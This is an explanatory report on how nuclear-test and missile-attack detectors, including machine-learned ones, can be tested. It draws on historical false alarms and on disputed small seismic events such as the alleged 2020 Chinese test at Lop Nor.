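Simulations are cheaper than explosions and can cover places where nobody could set one off. *Detecting Large Explosions with Machine Learning Models Trained on Synthetic Infrasound Data* describes two neural networks trained to detect the low-pitched sound of explosions, using 28,000 events simulated in realistic atmospheres. Both separated simulated explosions from background noise with more than 90 percent accuracy. They also correctly identified most of the real explosion signals from a field experiment called Humming Road Runner. "Most" could be well below 90 percent, but the trial showed that a detector trained only on simulations can work on real signals.

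Seismic simulations have to reproduce complicated rock. Jemberie needed examples of small explosions near North Korea's test site for *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China using augmented data*, but few exist. The study converted seismograms into images and classified them with VGG16, a neural network developed to recognise photographs. The training set had 3,800 seismograms from deeper events and 3,800 from shallow ones. Half of the shallow seismograms were synthetic.

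The network scored only 62 percent on shallow events, against 83 percent on deeper ones. Jemberie attributes the weak shallow score to a shortage of real shallow events and to simulations that left out scattering. Scattering is the deflection of waves by small irregularities in rock, and simulated seismograms are too simple without it.

The training set may have made this worse. All the synthetic seismograms were in the shallow class, so the network could do well in training by learning to recognise simulations, which would not help it recognise a real explosion.

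The labels are a separate problem, because Jemberie assumed that every shallow event was an explosion. Let *s* be the share of shallow records that really came from earthquakes, and *d* the network's true detection rate for explosions. If the network mistakes shallow earthquakes for explosions as often as it does deeper ones, 17 percent of the time, then:

0.62 = (1 − *s*)*d* + 0.17*s*

With no mislabelled records, *d* is 0.62. If 30 percent of the shallow records came from earthquakes, *d* would be 0.81. The same score could therefore come from a weak detector or a fairly good one, and more synthetic data would not show which it was. Finding out would require events with independently known causes, such as the chemical shot that EarthScope's *nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset* describes as ground truth for testing detection algorithms.

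### Checking the stand-ins against nuclear tests

Seismologists have compared chemical explosions with nuclear records, so they know that chemical explosions lead to overestimates of yield and may be misleading in dry sediment. Nobody can check the stand-ins for a missile attack this way.

Even in seismology, researchers have compared chemical and nuclear explosions under only a few conditions. The direct comparisons described here were all in Nevada, in granite, alluvium and tuff, and Pyle and Walter say that other regions need more data. The evidence is strongest for tuff at about one kiloton and for granite at stations more than 170 kilometres away. For small nuclear tests recorded nearby, the only evidence comes from Hazebrook. None of the chemical shots was between 51 and 1,100 tonnes, a range that includes the CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold for identification.

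These experiments provide no chemical stand-ins for nuclear tests much larger than a kiloton, but seismologists have less need of them at that size because most of the surviving nuclear records come from larger tests. They need stand-ins most for small tests, where they have the fewest nuclear records to check the stand-ins against.

More chemical shots can't supply the missing nuclear records, but they can improve the physical models used in their place. Walter reports that existing models do not correctly predict how the waves change between small and large shots. The next phase of the Source Physics Experiment, at Rock Valley in Nevada, is meant to compare a chemical explosion with a shallow natural earthquake. Most earthquakes are much deeper than explosions, which makes it hard to tell whether their waves differ because of the source or the depth. The team plans to drill into a fault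 there that produces shallow earthquakes. The rock at the site of the shot will probably be dolomite, which the earlier shots did not cover.

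## What attack-warning systems can be tested on

Rockets take off somewhere in the world on most days, so the people who run attack-warning systems can do some of their testing on real events. They can measure how many launches their satellites detect, how well their radars track a missile, and how often their equipment reports missiles that don't exist. But they have never seen a nuclear missile attack, which is the event the systems are meant to identify.

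### Real launches

The American warning system compares the infrared light of a burning rocket engine with recordings from earlier missiles, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the US Senate. Each test flight adds to those recordings and tests whether the satellites detect it. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from the US defence secretary to President Carter, put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year.

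That is a lot of evidence by the standards of test monitoring. If the satellites detected 55 launches out of 55 in one year, the 95 percent lower bound on their detection rate would be 0.95, compared with 0.61 for a detector that recognised all six North Korean tests. Ten such years would raise the satellites' bound to 0.995. Attack warning therefore has real data, at least on detecting launches. The calculation assumes that someone knows about every launch, because one that the satellites missed and nobody announced would not be counted.

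The supply of launches has grown since then. There were more than 250 orbital launch attempts in 2024, and recent wars have added many missiles. Iran fired roughly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024 and several hundred more in June 2025. Governments seldom publish how many of these launches their satellites detected. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian institute, cites reports that American satellites detected every Scud that Iraq fired in 1991. An intercontinental missile should be easier to detect because it is much larger than a Scud and its engines burn for longer.

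Most launches, though, come from familiar places, a few at a time. A large nuclear attack might involve hundreds of missiles within minutes, some of them from submarines. Iran's salvos are probably the closest real stand-in, but those missiles were smaller and flew much shorter distances.

Real flights also test tracking, and sometimes they expose a weakness. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of their training. American sensors detected them, but the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) by William Odom, a military aide at the White House. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out an attack.

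Five months earlier, a radar on the American west coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) recorded the alarm that day. Hart and Goldwater attribute it to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The radar had detected a real object, but the system misidentified it despite reporting high confidence.

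Even a perfect track doesn't show what a missile is carrying. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried no nuclear warhead, but a satellite that detects only the exhaust plume could not have shown that. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* explains that a strike becomes unmistakably nuclear only when the weapon explodes. American satellites therefore also carry sensors for the flash, radiation and electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Today's sensors have never recorded a real one, because no country has exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980.

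### Thousands of events that were not attacks

Attack warning also has a large supply of known negatives, meaning real alerts that turned out not to be attacks. In 1980 American officers handled alerts in three stages. Duty officers at four command posts first discussed the data in a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses warnings, saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted them:

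| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists another threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) mentions only a display conference that day.

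Officers examined 147 possible threats in 18 months, about two a week, and none was an attack. The routine conferences followed a change to the sensors or a physical signal, such as natural infrared light that looked like a rocket's. A team with access to such records could measure quite precisely how often new software mistakes a harmless signal for a missile. It would also have to measure missed launches, because making a detector less sensitive easily reduces false alarms. Hart and Goldwater call balancing missed launches against false alarms a continuing problem.

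### Missiles that existed only in computers

A few false alarms went much further than the rest:

| Date and country | Cause | Duration | How people recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Simulated attack in the live warning system | Under 6 minutes, or 8 in another account | Satellites and radars were working and showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Faulty chip in communications equipment | About 32 minutes | No sensor data, and the numbers made no sense |
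| 6 June 1980, United States | The same chip | 17 minutes, until bomber crews stood down | No sensor data |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Probably sunlight reflected off high clouds | At least a few minutes | The visual picture showed no launch, and five missiles seemed too few |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Norwegian research rocket | Disputed; the flight took about 20 minutes | Probably by its path, towards the North Pole |

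Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Brown's explanation of the November 1979 alarm. A test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, noticed details that did not fit a real attack. They also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles.

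The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), like Brown, reports that every command had identified the data as false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the first false data. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but the president was not aboard.

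Newspapers blamed the false alarm on someone loading the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that explanation a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the precise failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

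The false missiles appeared in NORAD's processed data but not in the direct feeds from the sensors. Software that read only the processed data would probably have reported an attack, but it could have detected the contradiction if it had also read the direct feeds. Lin's argument that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack that day therefore depends on which data the AI read.

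The Soviet Union had similar accidents. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes this accident and one in March 1979, when a computer treated an American missile trajectory stored for calibration as real.

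The alarms of June 1980 began even further from the sensors. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, to show that the lines worked. A faulty chip began replacing some zeros with twos at random. On 3 June SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. The Pentagon's screen began showing missiles 12 minutes after SAC's, including 220 that had supposedly already landed. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

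Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD installed a program to catch any repeat of the error, but it missed one on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the line-checking message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It also built a separate $16 million centre for testing software.

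Testing on held-out sensor records would not have exposed any of these faults, because the sensors worked properly. A machine-learned detector could classify every recorded launch correctly and still be part of a system that reports 2,020 missiles because of a faulty 46-cent chip. Testing a detector on real launches is therefore only part of testing a warning system.

### Real signals with harmless causes

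The 1983 alarm did begin with a sensor. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the Soviet satellite Cosmos 1382 was in line with an American missile base in Montana and the sun at the time. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox high clouds over the base could have reflected it straight into the satellite's sensor. The computer reported five launches, one after another, as different clouds caught the light.

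Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to reduce background light, but that night it probably made the background much brighter. The system had formally entered service only in December 1982, so this was its first September on duty. An official commission blamed software that processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting, which is consistent with the theory about clouds.

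The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles were too few for a real attack and knew that the new system was unreliable. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

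Something similar had happened in 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. In both cases a sensor detected a natural signal that its designers had not allowed for. The year after its own false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to see the American bases from a second angle. By 2000, Forden and colleagues add, Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena to help it design better systems. Those records could be as useful for a machine-learned detector as recordings of missiles.

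A real rocket set off the 1995 alarm, and the Russian radar tracked it correctly. American and Norwegian scientists had launched a Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and was much larger than earlier rockets from that site. On radar it resembled a Trident II, an American submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch by letter about a month in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. A better detector could not have supplied the information in that letter.

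People still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and a former Russian diplomat who said the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin said he had used the briefcase. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source confirms it and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day.

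### What quiet years can show

Peacetime records can put a limit on the rate of false alarms. Suppose alarms of some kind happen at random, *r* times a year on average. The chance of having none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a quiet record:

upper bound = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

| Years without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on false alarms per year |
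|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.075 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

Forty years without a false alarm would therefore rule out rates above 0.075 a year, or about one every 13 years. The true rate could be far lower, but we couldn't show that from the record alone. At 0.075 a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in the next decade would be 53 percent.

The result depends on what counts as a false alarm. There may never have been a decade without minor errors. GAO found in 1985 that false events had continued despite NORAD's repairs. The National Security Archive cites the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without leading to any alert. The record is much better for false alarms serious enough to involve the president. Hart and Goldwater reported that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. Most later records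 are secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly what value of *T* to use.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. If a government replaced its warning software with a neural network, 40 years without a false alarm under the old software would be little evidence about the new software. After the network's first year without a false alarm, the upper bound would be three false alarms a year.

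Stored data could shorten the wait. If a government had kept ten years of raw sensor data, engineers could run the new software on all of it in much less than ten years, though they would need to keep that data out of training. If the software raised no false alarms, the upper bound on false alarms caused by errors in reading the sensors would fall to 0.3 a year. The trial would miss failures like those of 1979 and 1980, which began in other parts of the system.

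Years without an attack don't show how often a warning system would miss one, and a low false alarm rate can even be a sign that the system requires too much evidence before reporting an attack. *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this problem in the sensors for nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome". If two independent sensors each detect 90 percent of explosions and either one can raise the alarm, together they catch 99 percent. Software that requires both to agree would produce fewer false alarms in peacetime but catch only 81 percent of explosions.

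### Why a crisis may be different

Most quiet years contain little or no nuclear crisis. Suppose that crises took up 1 percent of a 40-year record without false alarms, which is 0.4 years, or about five months. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate during crises would then be 3/0.4, or 7.5 a year. At that rate, a one-month crisis would have a 46 percent chance of producing a false alarm. The real rate is probably much lower, but five months of data is too little to confirm that.

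The data are likely to change because armed forces move, hold exercises and may test missiles, and commanders may adjust their own sensors to watch more closely. Even in peacetime, officers held conferences when they repositioned sensors, because repositioning them could produce unusual readings. An enemy might also interfere on purpose. Falcone and colleagues describe false data that an attacker could feed into a warning system, either to create imaginary missiles or to hide real ones. *Bolt Out of the Blue* adds that an enemy could cause a series of false alarms to make officers reluctant to report a real attack.

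A crisis also changes how people judge an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says staff were sceptical of the 1979 warning from the start because tension between the superpowers was low. Podvig thinks Soviet officers could dismiss alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. During such a crisis, the same expectation would make an alarm more believable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

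Some of this change in belief would be reasonable. If a system detects 90 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 900. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm raises it to about 0.09 percent. If the chance on a day of crisis is one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to 47 percent. Officers who correctly dismiss every alarm in peacetime have therefore not shown that they could tell a real attack from a false alarm when either is plausible.

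Some of the ways people recognised past false alarms would work less well in a crisis. If working satellites and radars detected nothing, that would still be strong evidence against an attack. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles would be weaker if the two sides were already fighting and a limited strike seemed possible.

Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger by asking whether the crews of June 1980 could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. The crews were good at recognising bad data, but there was some confusion afterwards while they looked for the cause. False alarms, however many there are, cannot show how crews would handle a real attack in that situation.

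### Machine learning in warning systems

Engineers could train a neural network for attack warning on thousands of recorded launches, cloud reflections and falling rocket bodies, and test it on records they had set aside. But if the network's task is to identify an attack, the correct answer for every one of these records is "no attack".

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes training an algorithm on past false alarms so that it can provide reasons for restraint when a new alarm looks convincing. The idea is attractive, but a program that always answered "false alarm" would score 100 percent on that dataset. The well-documented cases are also few and have little in common, so an algorithm trained on the chip, the clouds and the Norwegian rocket might not recognise the next cause. A narrower version seems more promising,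 in which software checks an alarm against a list of specific faults and natural signals and reports any match.

No government has publicly confirmed that a machine-learned detector decides whether a nuclear attack is under way, and SIPRI reported that human-written rules were still the norm in 2024. Automation is much older, and neither raising an alarm nor labelling it by size requires machine learning. In 1983, Soviet software detected the supposed launches, and the system automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Podvig also reports that the Russian system labels alarms by size, from "a single target" to "a massive launch".

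Plans and proposals differ between countries:

- **United States:** Falcone and colleagues report that the modernisation of nuclear command may include machine learning, and they expect it to help warning crews cope with a growing flow of sensor data. This is a possible use, and they do not describe a working system.
- **China:** The proposals that the Jamestown Foundation reported, for merging sensor data with machine learning, don't show what the Chinese military has installed.
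- **Russia:** The government publishes little about its warning software, so outsiders can't tell how much of it, if any, is machine-learned. The stakes are high, because Russia's nuclear doctrine has since 2020 allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch. Podvig cautions that this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that it need not be Russia's preferred option.
- **States with few sensors:** Machine learning for attack warning is mostly speculative here. A country without its own warning satellites has fewer launches to train on and may have no second kind of sensor to check an alarm against. *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives the example of India and Pakistan, where a power cut from a solar storm could look like the effect of a nuclear explosion during a crisis.

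Official promises of human control mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, and suggests that all nuclear-armed states could make the same commitment. Such a promise would still allow a machine-learned program to tell a president that an attack was under way. The United States went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. These are political statements, and other countries cannot check whether a government keeps them.

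A human can also be involved without being able to check the machine. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 whose new software reports an incoming missile but no longer gives access to the raw sensor data. Losing that access would matter a great deal, because officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing NORAD's processed warning with direct data from the satellites and radars.

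## Small and disputed events whose cause is not known

A government that breaks the test ban will probably keep its explosions small and may try to muffle them. Seismologists have few small nuclear tests on which to try their detectors, so the worry that real events are evidence only about similar events is most serious for small explosions. Small seismic events have also led to disputed claims of secret nuclear tests, in Russia in 1997, North Korea in 2010 and China in 2020. Seismologists have largely explained the first two events, but the cause of the third is still unknown.

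### The accusation about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty.

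Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On 11 February China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries.

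On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nor test site, about 720 kilometres away. Floyd then said in a second statement that the CTBTO's network had detected two very small events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a likely test, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

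Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, says it is unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in the second statement. The statements don't contradict each other, since the network can detect a signal that is too weak to show what caused it. The three-station minimum for the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin may also help explain why the first statement omitted the events. The bulletin's only entry for the region that day was at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the disputed events.

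In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington think tank, searched geological databases and found no event at the test site on 22 June. They did find a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away at 6:38 p.m. local time (10:38 UTC), which is almost certainly the later event in the bulletin.

Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change but call the images inconclusive, because a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in one of these tunnels without leaving anything visible from above.

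### Two signals at one station

The Makanchi station is an array, a group of seismometers spread over a few kilometres. Seismologists can estimate a wave's direction from the order in which it reaches the instruments, and the distance to its source from the delay between the P and S waves. With several stations, they can check these estimates against each other. With only one, an error of ten degrees in direction moves the estimated location of an event 720 kilometres away sideways by about 127 kilometres.

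The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are well over 100 kilometres from the test site, according to Osugi. They are also roughly 870 kilometres from Makanchi, whereas Yeaw's figure was 720. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found a signal from the Lop Nor region at the same time but said that nobody could locate it precisely. The coordinates therefore weaken but don't disprove the claim that the event was at the test site.

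The signal partly supports the American claim, because NORSAR found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they usually are for an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good record. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said the event could still have been natural (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

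The 12-second gap between the two events makes the ratio harder to measure. At this distance, S waves arrive more than a minute after P waves, and each set lasts many seconds. The second event's waves would therefore have reached Makanchi while the first event's were still passing, and a seismologist would have had to separate the two signals before calculating either event's ratio.

### Explosion, earthquake or mine blast

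Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. ThePrint's *'Not consistent with earthquake'* (2026) reports that he ruled out an earthquake and a mining blast. He did not publish an analysis that other seismologists could check.

The best public case for his view is *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German research institute SWP. It argues that the second signal could have come from the chamber collapsing after the explosion. A collapse followed North Korea's 2017 test by eight and a half minutes. But the explosion and the collapse would have to be in the same place, and the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. The collapse theory therefore requires at least one location to be badly wrong. That is quite possible for such weak signals, but the same uncertainty makes it harder to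 say that either event was at the test site.

SWP also argues from the size of the explosion. It reports an American estimate of 10 tonnes of TNT, which assumes the explosion was not muffled. If muffling reduced the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tonnes, which SWP considers too large for the weapons experiments that the treaty allows. This argument is circular because the larger yield follows only if China muffled the explosion, which is part of what SWP is trying to show. Without muffling, the signal fits an ordinary chemical explosion of about 10 tonnes.

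NORSAR's starting estimate, as Osugi reports it, was itself uncertain, at 3 to 15 tonnes, and multiplying that range by 20 to 40 gives 60 to 600 tonnes. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of only a few tonnes could have caused the shaking. He saw nothing in the published information that pointed specifically to an explosion, a nuclear device or the test site.

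SWP calls the evidence inconclusive, though it thinks China's failure to offer a convincing explanation makes the accusation more credible. That seems a weak reason, because China may not know which of many small events the United States means, or may refuse to share data about a military site regardless of what happened there.

Radioactive gas from the site would have shown that fission took place, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. It is too late to look for the xenon isotope that revealed North Korea's first test, because its half-life is about five days. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Science that China's earthquake agency must have records from stations much closer to Lop Nor. Those records could show where the events were and whether they resembled explosions, but outsiders can't see most of them.

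Diplomacy had not settled the matter by the autumn of 2026 either. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the United States and China were holding quiet talks amid American doubts about China's compliance. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. A visit could reveal an undeclared chamber, but it might not show what happened there in 2020.

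### Searching with the waves of earlier events

Ordinary detection software looks for a sudden rise in ground motion. It divides the average motion over a short recent period by the average over a longer one, and reports a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. The method works for signals of any shape, but only if they stand out from the noise.

Waveform cross-correlation looks for a particular shape instead. A program takes the record of an earlier event, called a template, and slides it along new data from the same station. At each position it calculates:

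CC = Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / √(Σ *x*ᵢ² · Σ *y*ᵢ²)

Here *x*ᵢ is the ground motion in the template at moment *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the motion in the new record. CC is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape, even if one is much smaller, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Random noise has the same sign as the template about as often as the opposite sign, so it largely cancels out in the sum, while a matching signal adds up. A program can therefore find signals that a person would not see in the record.

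Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports that the method lowers the size of the smallest detectable signal by about a factor of ten. In earlier trials, analysts reviewed events found this way and confirmed 50 to 70 percent more events than the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed. The extra events met the bulletin's criteria, but the bulletin omits them because the CTBTO has no procedure for including them.

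Kitov used the method to search for the alleged Chinese test. Because the accusation included a date but no clear time, he searched all of 21–23 June 2020. He used 76 templates, chosen to cover the region, from earlier events in the bulletin. A second program then checked whether matching signals at different stations could have come from one event near the template, giving more weight to stations that usually record events there.

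The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, where we would expect about 11 if events were spread evenly through the day. Most were in places with a history of seismic activity. Kitov concludes that most of them probably came from open-pit mines and other industry. No analyst had reviewed the candidates, so some may not have been real events.

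The search area includes both of the CTBTO's locations, but Kitov does not list the candidates' times or coordinates. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the search found the two events at 09:18. That time falls within the busy industrial period, which is weak evidence for a mine blast, though a test crew might also prefer to work in the daytime.

If the search did miss them, that would prove little, because a template detects only events close to it, within several kilometres when the station is at a regional distance. If each of the 76 templates covered a circle with a radius of ten kilometres, together they would cover about 4 percent of the search area. The program also required enough support from reliable stations, so an event recorded clearly only at Makanchi might not have passed. The CTBTO's analysts had confirmed one event in those three days, at 10:38 on 22 June. The search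 found it, but placed it rather far from its location in the bulletin.

Cross-correlation is therefore very sensitive to events like those already on record but can miss others. Kitov took his templates from bulletin events that began in 2003, after China's last declared test in 1996, so none of them came from a nuclear test. A new test in an unfamiliar tunnel might not match any of them.

The search does show how many small events an analyst has to choose from. Ten candidates a day is about 3,650 a year. If only 2 percent of them looked like explosions at one station, about 73 events a year would seem suspicious even without a nuclear test. Mine blasts could easily raise that number. An analyst who searched several years of records for a suspicious event near Lop Nor would probably find one.

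The signal would be much stronger evidence if secret intelligence had pointed to 22 June before anyone looked at the seismic records. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake and tsunami group in California, guesses that AI is one reason the event came up again after more than five years. If so, the strength of the evidence would depend largely on how often the AI program mistakes harmless events of this size, recorded at this distance, for nuclear tests.

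### North Korea in May 2010

An earlier dispute began in May 2010, when monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or particles of barium-140 and lanthanum-140, all products of nuclear fission. On 12 May North Korea's state newspaper had claimed that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion. Few outsiders believed the claim, and the CTBTO's stations had reported no explosion.

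In 2012 the Swedish radioactivity specialist Lars-Erik De Geer argued that North Korea had carried out two small nuclear tests in the spring of 2010, with yields of 50 to 200 tonnes. He based part of his argument on the ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140 in the samples. Fission produces almost no lanthanum-140 directly, but barium-140 decays into it, so the ratio rises for about two weeks before levelling off. From this ratio, De Geer estimated that fission had occurred around 11 May. He later revised his claim to a single test. Sceptics suggested that a reactor could have released the same substances.

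The seismologists David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards then used cross-correlation to search the records of a station in north-east China for an explosion on the days De Geer had proposed. They found none, and concluded that any unmuffled explosion near the test site must have been smaller than about one tonne.

In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported finding a signal after all, using data from more stations. They located its source at the test site on 12 May, estimated the magnitude at 1.44, and identified the event as an explosion of about 2.9 tonnes. De Geer's range of yields could be right only if muffling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of roughly 17 to 69.

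Kim, Richards and Schaff re-examined the event with Karl Koch, using stations in north-east China. In 2017 they reported that its P and S waves looked like those of an earthquake. Most seismologists now seem to accept this, and the usual count of North Korean tests is still six. However, a small earthquake could not have produced the radioactive traces, so they have no agreed explanation.

Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, later searched the same period using data from two stations, in Russia and South Korea, each a little over 400 kilometres from the test site. They used aftershocks of the last two tests as templates and accepted a detection only if its waves reached the two stations about 5.3 to 5.5 seconds apart, as waves from the test site do. Signals from working mines in the area never passed this check.

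From January 2009 to September 2016, the search found no events near the site apart from the announced tests and their aftershocks. This is evidence against a seventh test, but it is not decisive, because an event of magnitude 1.44 may have been too small for the two stations to detect. Kitov and colleagues also explain that templates from earthquake-like events work best for finding other earthquake-like events, so their aftershock templates were not ideal for finding an explosion.

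The two studies that found a seismic signal from 2010 reached opposite conclusions about its cause. A researcher testing a detector on the event might have counted "explosion" as correct in 2015 but would have had to count it as a false alarm by 2017.

### The Kara Sea in August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested many of its nuclear weapons. American officials suspected a nuclear test, partly because American satellites had seen activity at the test site. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty less than a year earlier.

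Seismologists soon located the event more accurately, under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They also found that a smaller shock had followed a few hours later at about the same place, as they would expect after an earthquake. Researchers compared the event's P and S waves with those that stations in northern Europe had recorded from earlier Soviet nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, and found that the event's waves looked more like an earthquake's.

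In November 1997 the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. Seismologists generally regard it as an earthquake.

The 1997 event was easier to explain than the 2020 one because it was larger and several stations had useful records. Its magnitude was 3.5, compared with 2.75 for the 2020 event, which means about 5.6 times as much ground motion. Seismologists made more progress with the 2010 event, although it was far smaller, because they had records from stations close to it.

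A larger event near Lop Nor in 2022 was easier to classify. It had a magnitude of 4.8 and moved the ground more than 100 times as much as an event of magnitude 2.75 would. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared it with earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests in the region, and found that its waves looked more like those of the earthquakes.

### Explosions hidden by earthquakes

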